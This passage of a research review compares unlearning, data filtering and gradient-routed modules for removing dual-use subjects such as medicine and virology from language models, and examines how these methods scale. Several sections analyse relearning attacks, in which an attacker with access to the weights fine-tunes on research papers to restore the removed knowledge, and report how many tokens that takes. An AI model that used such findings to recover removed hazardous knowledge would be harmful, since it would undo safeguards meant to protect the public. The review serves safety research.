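Shah and colleagues call this score entanglement, but it measures connections within the subject the model should forget, not between that subject and the knowledge the model should retain. The score depends only on the graph and the wording of the prompt, so it is the same for every model and can't show whether larger models mix the two more.

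The study tested two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. One, WHP (named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*), retrains the model to give generic answers. The other combines gradient ascent on the material to be forgotten with a penalty for changing the model's output on other text. Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations between connectedness and recall of 0.39 to 0.51. WHP weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent reversed it, to between −0.14 and −0.25, so better-connected facts were now less likely to be recalled.

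Shah and colleagues then fitted two logistic regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay fixed. In the first, which predicts whether an answer is factually correct, the coefficient for model size is +0.42. In the second, which predicts whether the model makes something up, it is +0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Larger models therefore gave more correct answers, but size had no clear effect on how often they made things up.

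Neither coefficient measures resistance to unlearning. The 28,800 responses cover 2 subjects, 1,200 prompts per subject, 4 models and 3 conditions, one of which is the untreated model. The regressions allow the effect of connectedness to differ between treated and untreated models, but not the effect of size. The +0.42 coefficient for size could therefore mean only that larger models knew more about Harry Potter and the Senate before unlearning.

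The drop in recall at each size is more informative. The figures below show how many percentage points factual recall fell after unlearning, when Shah and colleagues questioned the models directly.

| | OPT-2.7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, WHP | 27 | 22 | 19 | 18 |
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 34 | 37 | 42 | 41 |
| Senators, WHP | 30 | 29 | 8 | 5 |
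| Senators, gradient ascent | 34 | 36 | 32 | 27 |

WHP removed less knowledge from the larger models on both Harry Potter and senators. Gradient ascent removed somewhat more from the larger models on Harry Potter and somewhat less on senators. The models kept 93% to 95% of their general ability throughout, so the amount of general ability lost per point of forgetting depends mostly on how much knowledge the method removed.

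The two methods' results differ most for Llama-2-13B on senators. Averaged over all prompt phrasings, WHP lowered the model's factual recall from 55.5% to 50.6%, while gradient ascent lowered it to 29.4%. A developer who tried only WHP might conclude that a model of this size can hardly be made to forget real people, when much of the difficulty came from the method.

The models in the table differ in training data as well as size. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B had the same training data, and WHP lowered their scores on senators by 29 and 5 points respectively, which suggests an effect of size. But it lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B, which is barely larger than Llama-2-7B, by only 8 points. The newer model trained on several times as much text, which probably mentioned these senators more often. Given Krishnan and colleagues' result, that would be expected to make the knowledge harder to remove.

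### Isolated facts and whole subjects

Apart from Li and colleagues' work, all of these results concern biographies, novels or simple facts such as capital cities. The fictional writers in TOFU, the 60 people in Sun and colleagues' study and the people in the GPT-2 experiment's biographies are all invented. Invented people are convenient because researchers know exactly what each model has seen about them. But facts about them are unusually easy to separate from other knowledge, because an imaginary writer's birthplace is an arbitrary detail, like the name of a capital city in Allen-Zhu's example.

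Much of a science, by contrast, follows from general principles that its branches share. Experiments on biographies therefore probably underestimate collateral damage, and they can't test most kinds of reconstruction.

Even in Sun and colleagues' experiment, details that many people shared survived better than unique ones. On average, the models treated with MMUnlearner could still give a forgotten person's nationality in 83% of cases but their identity number in only 31%. This is partly because common values are easy to guess. For example, 41 of the 60 people took no medication, and the models got that detail right 99% of the time. Training on the retained people also keeps reinforcing any value they share with the forgotten ones. Much of the biology a developer would want to remove likewise overlaps with biology they would want to keep.

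The two tasks also differ in how far the change should spread. Removing one person's biography should not affect anyone else's, but removing a subject has to affect facts the developer never listed, because nobody can list every hazardous fact. Li and colleagues trained RMU on research papers and code, without the test questions. They also held back 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to publish, and accuracy fell on these as well as on the public ones. The damage to introductory virology is the same kind of spread, extending further than it should.

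RMU relies on forget-domain text producing different activations from other text. One invented biography looks much like another, which may be why methods like RMU do badly on individual people. When Di Gennaro and colleagues ran RMU on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, the overlap between the model's answers and the ones it was meant to forget fell only from 0.98 to 0.92. Sun and colleagues tried a descendant of RMU built for reasoning models, and at every size it also wiped out nearly everything the model had learned about the people it was meant to remember. How well a method scales on biographies is therefore a poor guide to how it would scale on virology.

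Choosing which text to preserve is also harder when the goal is to remove a whole subject. In TOFU, the retained biographies are a complete list of the related material that a method should leave intact. Li and colleagues assembled biology text for the same purpose, but RMU worked better when they used general Wikipedia articles instead, because training on text too similar to the forget domain retaught the model some of the removed knowledge.

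## Filtering medical text from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters

To isolate the effect of size, Rathi and Radford trained models from scratch, using the same recipe at every size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At each size they compared four versions: one trained on unfiltered text, one trained without medical documents, and two trained on those documents with some of the medical text left out.

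### Drawing a line between medicine and biology

Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine on the topics in three sets of medical exam questions. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology, neurology, virology and immunology. It excludes public health, psychiatry, and any biochemistry or genetics without a medical use. A biology textbook would contain both medical and non-medical material under this definition.

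To label individual tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They applied it to Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. One AI model wrote a short description of each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. The researchers then dropped features whose descriptions fitted poorly, leaving 600.

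A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of those features at four standard deviations above their average. A token next to it then got the same label if it activated even one medical feature weakly, and the label could spread from neighbour to neighbour. This way, the label could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

The two-feature rule helps keep biology from being classed as medicine. Ordinary biochemical terms often activate a general health feature, so a looser rule would have flagged them. Rathi and Radford also found better medical features in Gemma's later layers. They suspect that the distinction between medicine and biology becomes clearer late in the model's processing.

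Running Gemma over a whole training corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. The classifier reads text in both directions because the words after "virus" may show whether the term is medical or about computing. It agrees with the original labels about 89% of the time.

The two token filters, masking and removal, differ in whether the model receives the flagged words as input. Suppose the classifier flags "aspirin" and "headache" in the sentence "She took aspirin and her headache went away." Under masking, both words stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. It can still use them when learning to predict "went away", so some medical information reaches it through context. Removal replaces each flagged word with a placeholder.

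Filtering by token has an advantage because medical text is spread in small amounts across most documents. Only about 23% of documents contain no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens are medical. The document classifier flags only 18% of documents, so at least 19% are more than a tenth medical and still reach the model. A stricter document filter would catch more of these but would also discard their nonmedical text.

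### How far filtering set the models back

After document filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model had the same loss on medical text as an untreated model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. After token removal, the fraction was about 1/7,000. Under compute-optimal training, compute grows with the square of model size, so the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an untreated model with roughly 330 million parameters (1.8 billion ÷ √30), and the token-removal model about as well as one with roughly 22 million (1.8 billion ÷ √7,000).

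That last figure is odd, because the smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters. The usual estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

At 20 tokens per parameter, this gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations for the smallest model and 4.0 × 10²⁰ for the largest, about 890 times as many. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, the largest filtered model would match an untreated model trained with only an eighth of the smallest model's compute. According to their appendix, Rathi and Radford estimated the untreated compute by drawing straight lines through the untreated models' results on a log-log plot. To get 7,000, they would have had to extend the line past the smallest model.

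The figure of 7,000 may well be an extrapolation. The paper's table of model settings also lists a size of 13 million parameters, and 7,000 would fall within the measured range if an untreated model that small was tested. But the only use the paper describes for that size is as a deliberately weak classifier.

If so, the estimated slowdown is probably too high. No model can predict every word, so loss has a floor above zero. On a log-log plot, this floor makes the curve steeper among small models than among large ones. A straight line extended towards smaller models would therefore underestimate their loss and exaggerate the slowdown. It is safer to say only that token removal slowed the largest model by more than 890-fold. That is still a large effect, since the filtered model predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model a thirtieth of its size.

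### Why a widening gap still allows progress

The slowdown grew with model size, and Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening up to 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford relate this to the slopes of the scaling curves. Medical loss falls as a power of compute for both kinds of model, but the exponent is smaller for filtered models, so each increase in compute improves their medical loss less.

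A short derivation shows what follows from this. Write the two curves as

untreated loss = A × C^(−α)

filtered loss = B × C^(−β)

where C is compute, A and B are constants, and β is smaller than α. If S is the slowdown, the filtered loss at compute C equals the untreated loss at C ÷ S. Solving for S gives

S = (B ÷ A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The exponent 1 − β/α is positive whenever the filtered curve is flatter, so the slowdown S grows with compute. But the filtered model's equivalent untreated compute, C ÷ S, grows as C^(β/α), so it also rises unless β is zero. The table below uses an invented α of 0.05 to show what would happen over the 890-fold range of compute in this series.

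| Filtered exponent β | Growth in slowdown | Growth in equivalent untreated compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3.9-fold | 230-fold |
| 0.03 | 15-fold | 59-fold |
| 0.02 | 59-fold | 15-fold |
| 0.01 | 230-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 0 | 890-fold | None |

In every row, filtering becomes more effective as models grow, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. But the filtered models' medical knowledge stays constant only in the last row, because that requires the slowdown to increase as fast as compute.

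Document filtering clearly fell short of this. The largest document-filtered model matched an untreated model with 330 million parameters, while the smallest could hardly have done better than an untreated model of its own size, 61 million parameters. So the document-filtered models learned much more medicine as they grew, even though they fell further behind untreated models of the same size.

With token removal, the largest model was better at medicine than the smallest if the slowdown at 61 million parameters was above about 8 (7,000 ÷ 890), and worse if it was below that. Rathi and Radford describe the filtered models' slopes as smaller, not zero, which suggests some absolute improvement. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes a widening gap to unfiltered models improving faster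 than filtered ones, which also improved.

One reason to expect such improvement is that a filter with a fixed error rate misses more medical text as the training data grows. Suppose that medicine makes up 20% of a corpus and the filter misses 1% of that medicine. About 2.4 million medical tokens would reach a 61-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens, and 30 times as many, about 72 million, would reach a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 billion.

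### What filtered models could still answer

Loss on medical text is an indirect measure of what a model knows, so Rathi and Radford also tested their models on exam questions. They first trained each model briefly to answer multiple-choice questions in general. The filtered models then scored close to chance on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on MedQA-USMLE and the medical parts of MMLU. It also slightly lowered scores in biology, but did not affect scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science.

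The differences were larger when the models had to write their own answers. Rathi and Radford tested them on HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions like those people type into search engines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. Token filtering cut the rate of factually correct answers by up to 20-fold, and the rates of relevant and coherent answers about threefold. Document filtering reduced these rates less. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model said that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C, as if it had learned only the weather sense of the word.

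Besides lacking facts, the filtered models sometimes fell into repetitive loops. They could still write, since they did nearly as well as the untreated model on general instructions unrelated to medicine, but they seem to have lacked enough medical vocabulary to produce a sensible paragraph about medicine. Removing a narrower topic might leave a model far more fluent about it, which would make its wrong answers harder to spot.

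Filtered models could still recognise medical text. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on each model's activations to separate medical tokens from other tokens. The classifiers did somewhat worse on small token-filtered models than on unfiltered ones, but the difference shrank as models grew. Filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, though this was tested only at 61 million parameters. Rathi and Radford think filtered models learn to distinguish text they were trained on from text they weren't, without learning much about how medicine is organised.

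When Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions, the token-removal model refused them twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered text, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

### The cost to biology as models grow

Glarou and Jaggi provide better evidence on whether entanglement changes with scale, because they repeated document filtering and token removal on the same kind of medical text at four model sizes, whereas the slight drop in biology was measured at only one. They measured the loss on the correct answers to test questions. The table shows how much each filter raised this loss compared with a model of the same size trained without filtering. The ratios are calculated from their figures.

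| | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, rise in medical loss | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| Document filtering, rise in biology loss | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Biology loss per unit of medical loss | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Token removal, rise in medical loss | 2.39 | 2.47 | 2.61 | 3.04 |
| Token removal, rise in biology loss | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 1.01 |
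| Biology loss per unit of medical loss | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Neither ratio has a clear trend. Collateral damage per unit of forgetting was about the same at 1,030 million parameters as at 113 million, with a dip in between that may be noise. For the largest model, Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of tokens instead of 15%, so the last column for token removal partly reflects a stricter filter. They kept the document filter at 20% for every model, and its ratio follows the same pattern.

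Token removal also did most of its damage to biology, the neighbouring subject. It raised the loss on biology by at least 0.61 at every size, compared with at most 0.16 on MMLU's general questions. This fits the earlier argument about width, which gives no reason to expect larger models to separate closely related subjects better.

The ratios are more surprising when used to compare the two filters. Rathi and Radford found that, for the same damage to medicine, token filtering does less damage to other subjects than document filtering. In these figures, token removal did about twice as much damage to both medicine and biology, so the two filters did nearly equal damage to biology per unit of damage to medicine. The two findings are compatible if removing the last of a model's medical knowledge does the most damage to biology. A document filter strict enough to match token removal on medicine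 might then do much more damage to biology, but Glarou and Jaggi did not train one.

The choice of metric also matters. In the document-filtering rows, the rise in medical loss stayed at about 1.3 at every model size, so the gap did not widen by this measure, but the compute slowdown could still have grown.

### Relearning medicine from research papers

Rathi and Radford next simulated an attacker with access to the weights. They fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until it predicted such papers as well as the untreated model of the same size. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached this level fastest, and they reported the compute this took as a share of pretraining compute.

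The share fell with size for every method, and it fell fastest for RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the masking model 3 times as many and the token-removal model 13 times as many. Despite this low resistance, the RMU model's loss on medical text before fine-tuning was about three times as high as the token-removal model's. That loss dropped steeply within a couple of training steps.

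Much of the fall probably reflects the growth in pretraining tokens, which increase 30-fold from the smallest model in this series to the largest. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, restoring medical knowledge after token removal took 0.16 million tokens at 113 million parameters and 0.23 million at 1,030 million. That is a rise of about 40% in tokens but, at 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, a sixfold fall in their share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grew with size in their protein models, but they trained every size on the same number of tokens.

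RMU's steeper decline is harder to dismiss, since all the methods have the same denominator. But Rathi and Radford may have applied RMU in a way that put larger models at a disadvantage. They changed only three layers of each model, which is 43% of the smallest model's 7 layers but 9% of the largest model's 32. They also kept the strength of the push and the weight on preservation the same at every size. Part of the decline could therefore come from changing a smaller share of the layers in larger models. Tuning RMU separately for each size would test this.

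Rathi and Radford took their preservation text from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and novels and histories look nothing like biomedical papers. A model could therefore satisfy both halves of the RMU objective by scrambling anything that reads like modern science, without distinguishing medicine from biology. Such a crude change might be easy to undo, and it would probably harm the model's knowledge of biology more than RMU needs to. Results from this version of RMU are therefore little evidence of how cleanly the method can separate the two subjects.

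The 13-fold advantage of token removal over RMU is also uncertain. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, token removal required only about 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, but they applied RMU to a model that had already undergone document filtering, which favoured RMU. Comparing token removal with document filtering is fairer, because both teams tested document filtering on its own. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that token removal needed almost 9 times as many tokens as document filtering (13 ÷ 1.5) at 1.8 billion parameters, while Glarou and Jaggi found about 2 times as many at 1 billion. The difference in model size explains at most part of this gap. The teams also used different optimisers and may have set their filters at different thresholds.

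In absolute terms, the attacker needs little training text in every case. A few hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a few novels. But the attacker only has to match an untreated model of the same modest size, which has little medical knowledge.

### Labelling errors and stricter filters

All these results depend on a classifier that disagrees with its own training labels about 11% of the time. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. If the classifier is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, then

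error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

For a classifier with accuracy a = 0.89, flipping a tenth of the labels at random raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The slowdown fell as a power of the error rate, so the first few extra errors reduced it most. A more accurate classifier might therefore make filtering much more effective, while filtering could lose most of its benefit on a subject that is harder to label than medicine. Random flips are a simplification, because a real classifier tends to miss the same kind of passage repeatedly.

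A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold at which it flags a token, which catches more medical text but also removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford tried several thresholds with masking, again on models of up to 521 million parameters. Stricter filters made the models worse at everything. But as the models grew, those trained with stricter filters came closer to the ideal of high loss on medicine and low loss elsewhere.

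Their explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text but leaves a fair amount of everything else, and larger models learn efficiently enough to pick up the other subjects from what is left. If so, scale makes separation easier, because a crude filter does less harm to a larger model's knowledge of other subjects.

The same efficiency could help a model learn medicine from the passages that the filter misses, as Huang and colleagues' results on rare tasks suggest. If the filter leaves almost no medical text, larger models benefit mainly on the retained subjects, but if it leaves a small but steady amount, they may also improve at medicine. Nobody has shown how much text that takes for models much larger than these.

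Filtering also has to start early. In another set of runs, Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters on unfiltered text for the first 40% of pretraining and on filtered text after that. This made filtering about ten times less effective, so a developer can't save much money by filtering only the final stages.

Labels may get harder to obtain as models grow. Token-level labels required a sparse autoencoder with features for the right subject, and such features may not exist for a specialised hazard. Rathi and Radford therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents and trained a token classifier on these coarser labels. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained on token-level labels, but the gap widened as models got larger.

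Claude Sonnet 4 was also far more capable than any model in the experiment. A developer filtering data for a new frontier model may not have a labeller more capable than that model, and Rathi and Radford list the compute needed for reliable labels at a given model size as an open question. In an encouraging small-scale result, they trained a 224-million-parameter token classifier on labels from a 13-million-parameter one, and the larger classifier became more accurate than the smaller. Classifiers that labelled whole documents did not show this improvement.

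## Confining dual-use subjects to separate modules

Besides filtering and unlearning, developers can train a model on a dual-use subject while controlling which weights learn it, then delete those weights. If this removes the knowledge without much harm to the rest of the model, some of the mixing of dangerous and general knowledge in ordinary models must come from the way developers train them.

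### How gradient-routed modules work

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, a large set of neurons that processes each token separately. For each passage of training text, an algorithm computes the gradient, which is how each weight should change to improve the model's prediction. A passage about viruses can therefore change nearly every weight in the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some of these changes based on the passage's subject, so that passages on each subject change only a chosen part of the network.

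Roland and colleagues built on this idea with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. They add a small group of neurons to every MLP block for each dual-use subject. The neurons for one subject make up its module, and the rest of the network is the core. Each MLP block then computes

h_out = core(h_in) + m₁ · module₁(h_in) + m₂ · module₂(h_in) + …

where h_in and h_out are the activations going in and coming out, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. In the experiments on real dual-use text, training worked as follows.

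- On general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. A fifth of the time, one randomly chosen module also takes part and learns, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only half the time.
- After training, developers set m to 0 for the virology module, which removes its contribution from every layer.

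Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text. This is a simplification, because the core still learns half the time and can pick up some virology.

Roland and colleagues showed the effect of deleting a module in a small model trained on children's stories. They gave it the opening of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring noise outside his home. The model wrote that the boy met a small alien when its module for alien stories was on, and that he saw tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

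### Four subjects in a model with 800 million parameters

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, mostly educational web pages and code. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. The general text included scientific papers on other subjects, so that a model without a module would still have learned the format of a paper.

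The researchers compared GRAM with three alternatives. For filtering, they trained a separate model for each combination of subjects. For LoRA, they trained a core on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a small set of extra weights for each subject. For MaxEnt, an unlearning method, they trained a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about text from the subjects it was meant to forget.

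The scores below are compute ratios averaged over five configurations, one with no dual-use subjects turned on and four with one subject turned on in each. A score of 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary model of the same size trained on everything. "Core" is general text, "retain" is the dual-use subject that stays on, and "forget" covers the dual-use subjects that are off.

| | Core | Retain | Forget | Forget, after fine-tuning |
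|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

Deleting a GRAM module left the model with about as little knowledge of the subject as if it had never been trained on it. The model did about 3 points worse on general text than with filtering, a difference within the margin of error. MaxEnt appeared to remove the most knowledge, but fine-tuning brought most of it back.

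The average forget score combines results that vary widely by subject. With only its virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The last score means that, without its cybersecurity module, the model still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as an ordinary model three-quarters of the way through training. LoRA scored 0.72 on cybersecurity even though its core had never trained on those papers, so most of this ability must have come from general text.

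Roland and colleagues do not report a separate score for virology with its module off, but it can be estimated from their averages. If a subject's score doesn't depend on which other module is on, the four forget scores must average 0.543, so virology's is about 0.69 (4 × 0.543 − 0.07 − 0.65 − 0.76). On this estimate, removing virology worked slightly less well than removing nuclear physics and far less well than removing Lisp.

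### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, using about 20 tokens of general text per parameter and 1% as much dual-use text. They report results only for models that keep virology and lose the other three subjects. Their online summary describes virology as the forgotten subject, but the scores match the paper's description. At 800 million parameters, GRAM's scores on Lisp, nuclear physics and cybersecurity average 0.49, the same as its forget score in the table below. The trend therefore provides no evidence about removing virology, or any other part of biology, from larger models.

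| | 50M | 100M | 200M | 400M | 800M | 2B | 5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core, filtering | 0.927 | 0.917 | 0.912 | 0.937 | 0.991 | 0.969 | 0.977 |
| Core, GRAM | 0.921 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Core, LoRA | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.904 | 0.948 | 0.934 | 0.942 |
| Retain, filtering | 0.902 | 0.915 | 0.931 | 0.885 | 0.907 | 0.962 | 1.006 |
| Retain, GRAM | 0.939 | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 1.018 | 1.506 |
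| Retain, LoRA | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.949 | 0.951 | 0.972 | 1.048 |
| Forget, filtering | 0.665 | 0.581 | 0.540 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 0.427 | 0.419 |
| Forget, GRAM | 0.704 | 0.599 | 0.567 | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.434 | 0.420 |
| Forget, LoRA | 0.652 | 0.565 | 0.525 | 0.489 | 0.476 | 0.415 | 0.410 |
| After fine-tuning, filtering | 1.051 | 0.945 | 0.787 | 0.661 | 0.579 | 0.474 | 0.449 |
| After fine-tuning, GRAM | 1.089 | 0.987 | 0.843 | 0.719 | 0.613 | 0.502 | 0.448 |
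| After fine-tuning, LoRA | 1.024 | 0.936 | 0.780 | 0.658 | 0.566 | 0.459 | 0.437 |

The forget scores fell with each increase in model size for all three methods, while the core scores stayed level or rose slightly. For GRAM, the ratio of core performance lost (1 minus the core score) to forgotten-subject performance lost (1 minus the forget score) fell from 0.27 at 50 million parameters to 0.07 at 5 billion. By this measure, collateral damage per unit of forgetting fell by almost three-quarters. However, the core score is an average over general text, so damage to one neighbouring science would barely change it.

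The forget scores fell as the models grew, but barely changed between 2 and 5 billion parameters. It's hard to say whether the trend was levelling off, because Roland and colleagues trained each of the two largest sizes only once. All three methods also share the same untreated baseline at each size, so an unusually good or bad baseline would shift all their scores together.

GRAM's retain score of 1.506 at 5 billion parameters is an artefact of the training setup. In the smaller runs, the way Roland and colleagues combined batches diluted what each module learned, so they compensated by showing the modules dual-use text three or four times as often. They fixed the dilution for the largest run but kept the extra text. They applied the fix to every method at that size, so the other retain scores at 5 billion parameters are also hard to compare with those from the smaller runs. In a check at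 200 million parameters, the fix barely changed the forget scores.

Roland and colleagues suggest that the forget scores fall because small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger untreated models learn more that is specific to nuclear physics or cybersecurity, which a model that never trained on those subjects doesn't learn. On this explanation, the gap could widen because the untreated model learns more from the dual-use text, even if larger models don't keep subjects further apart.

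The change is also small compared with the growth in the models. Filtering's forget score corresponds to a 1.5-fold slowdown at the smallest size and a 2.4-fold slowdown at the largest, while training compute increased about 10,000-fold. (Token filtering's slowdown in the thousands came from a different subject and a different way of estimating compute.) Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the bigger models were still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms.

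### What half a million tokens of fine-tuning can show

Roland and colleagues tested relearning by fine-tuning on a fixed half a million tokens per forgotten subject, with up to 200 passes over the text, and recorded the best result. The table shows those tokens as a share of the subject's pretraining text, calculated from the researchers' data sizes, and how much the forget score rose after fine-tuning.

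| | 50M | 100M | 200M | 400M | 800M | 2B | 5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning text as a share of the subject's pretraining text | 22% | 10% | 5% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Rise in forget score, filtering | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Rise in forget score, GRAM | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Half a million tokens were enough to bring every treated model back to the level of an untreated one at 50 million parameters, but not at any larger size. This suggests that the number of tokens needed for relearning rises above half a million as models grow, but the test can't show how far. If every model needed a fifth of the subject's original text to recover fully, a 5-billion-parameter model would need about 50 million tokens, a hundred times what it got. It would look very resistant in this test even though the number of tokens it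 needed had only grown in proportion to its training data.

Anthropic says that getting around the protection became relatively harder and more expensive as models grew. That is a fair reading for an attacker with only half a million tokens of text, or perhaps fifty research papers. An attacker with a whole library of papers could do much better, and Roland and colleagues expect that more data or compute would recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

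The test is more informative for comparing methods at the same model size, because every method then gets the same text and the same target. From 100 million to 2 billion parameters, GRAM models recovered somewhat more than filtered ones, probably because the core had learned a little from dual-use text. At 5 billion parameters the difference disappeared, but that result comes from a single run.

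### How much leaks into the general weights

An earlier method gives a more direct measure of how much of a subject ends up outside its module. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) introduced Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves a few of a model's existing neurons and attention heads for the subject to be removed, called the forget domain. Text labelled as forget-domain changes only the reserved weights. On text labelled as safe, the model predicts with the reserved weights switched off. Unlabelled text, which may contain some of the forget domain, trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

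Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, to imitate a classifier that misses part of a dangerous subject, and measured

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss on Spanish) ÷ (unlabelled Spanish tokens the treated model saw)

In one run, the treated model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was about 0.007. If a filter missed the same Spanish text, leakage would be 1 by definition, because a model trained on the filtered data would learn from that text like any other.

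The likely reason for such low leakage is an effect called absorption. Labelled Spanish stories make the reserved weights good at Spanish, so the network relies heavily on them when it processes an unlabelled Spanish story, and training on that story mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues found support for this by measuring how strongly each kind of text changed each part of the network when they blocked nothing.

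They trained models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, and leakage was lower in larger models whatever share of the Spanish text was unlabelled. At 64 million parameters, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of that text unlabelled. Leakage fell even though the reserved part stayed the same size, which reduced its share of the neurons in each MLP block from an eighth to about 3%.

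However, the largest model trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, with the same batch size, so it also saw about eight times as much unlabelled Spanish. Because leakage is defined relative to that amount, it would have fallen about eightfold even if the number of leaked tokens had stayed constant. Spanish is also an easy subject to confine because many of its words don't appear in English, whereas virology and general biology share most of their vocabulary.

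Roland and colleagues ran a similar test with 400-million-parameter models on their four dual-use subjects. When they removed half of the labels, GRAM's forget score was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Fine-tuning raised GRAM's score to 0.76 and left filtering's at 0.85, so GRAM lost more than half of its advantage. However, they removed the labels at random. A real classifier's misses are more systematic, which may give a module fewer examples to learn from.

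If absorption also occurs in larger models, it would make them less likely to learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a classifier misses. The evidence on how leakage changes with size covers only models of up to 64 million parameters.

### Does the mixing come from training or from the subjects?

These results suggest that some entanglement comes from the training method. Ordinary training lets every passage change every weight, so knowledge of virology ends up in the same weights as everything else. GRAM uses the same subjects and the same compute, but part of the resulting model can be deleted with little effect on how well the model handles general text. The subjects therefore don't require all the mixing found in ordinary models.

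The strongest evidence for this comes from a test on the children's stories, with four topics as the forget domain. Roland and colleagues varied only how often the core learned from text on those topics.

| How often the core learned from the four topics | Core | Retain | Forget | Forget, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

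Letting the core learn from the topics made them much harder to remove. Roland and colleagues found that replacing GRAM's extra neurons with another type of module, LoRA-style weights, barely changed the results in a 100-million-parameter model. Switching to a different training procedure had a larger effect.

The same table also shows that when the core never learned from the four topics, the model did worse on all the other stories and on the topics it was supposed to keep. Some sharing between subjects evidently improves performance. Shilov and colleagues saw a larger loss when they confined biology to a small part of a model trained on Wikipedia. Even before deletion, the model was as bad at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. With a looser version, the model's biology performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with 30% less compute before deletion and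 88% less afterwards. But this version also reserved four times as many neurons, so the original module may simply have been too small.

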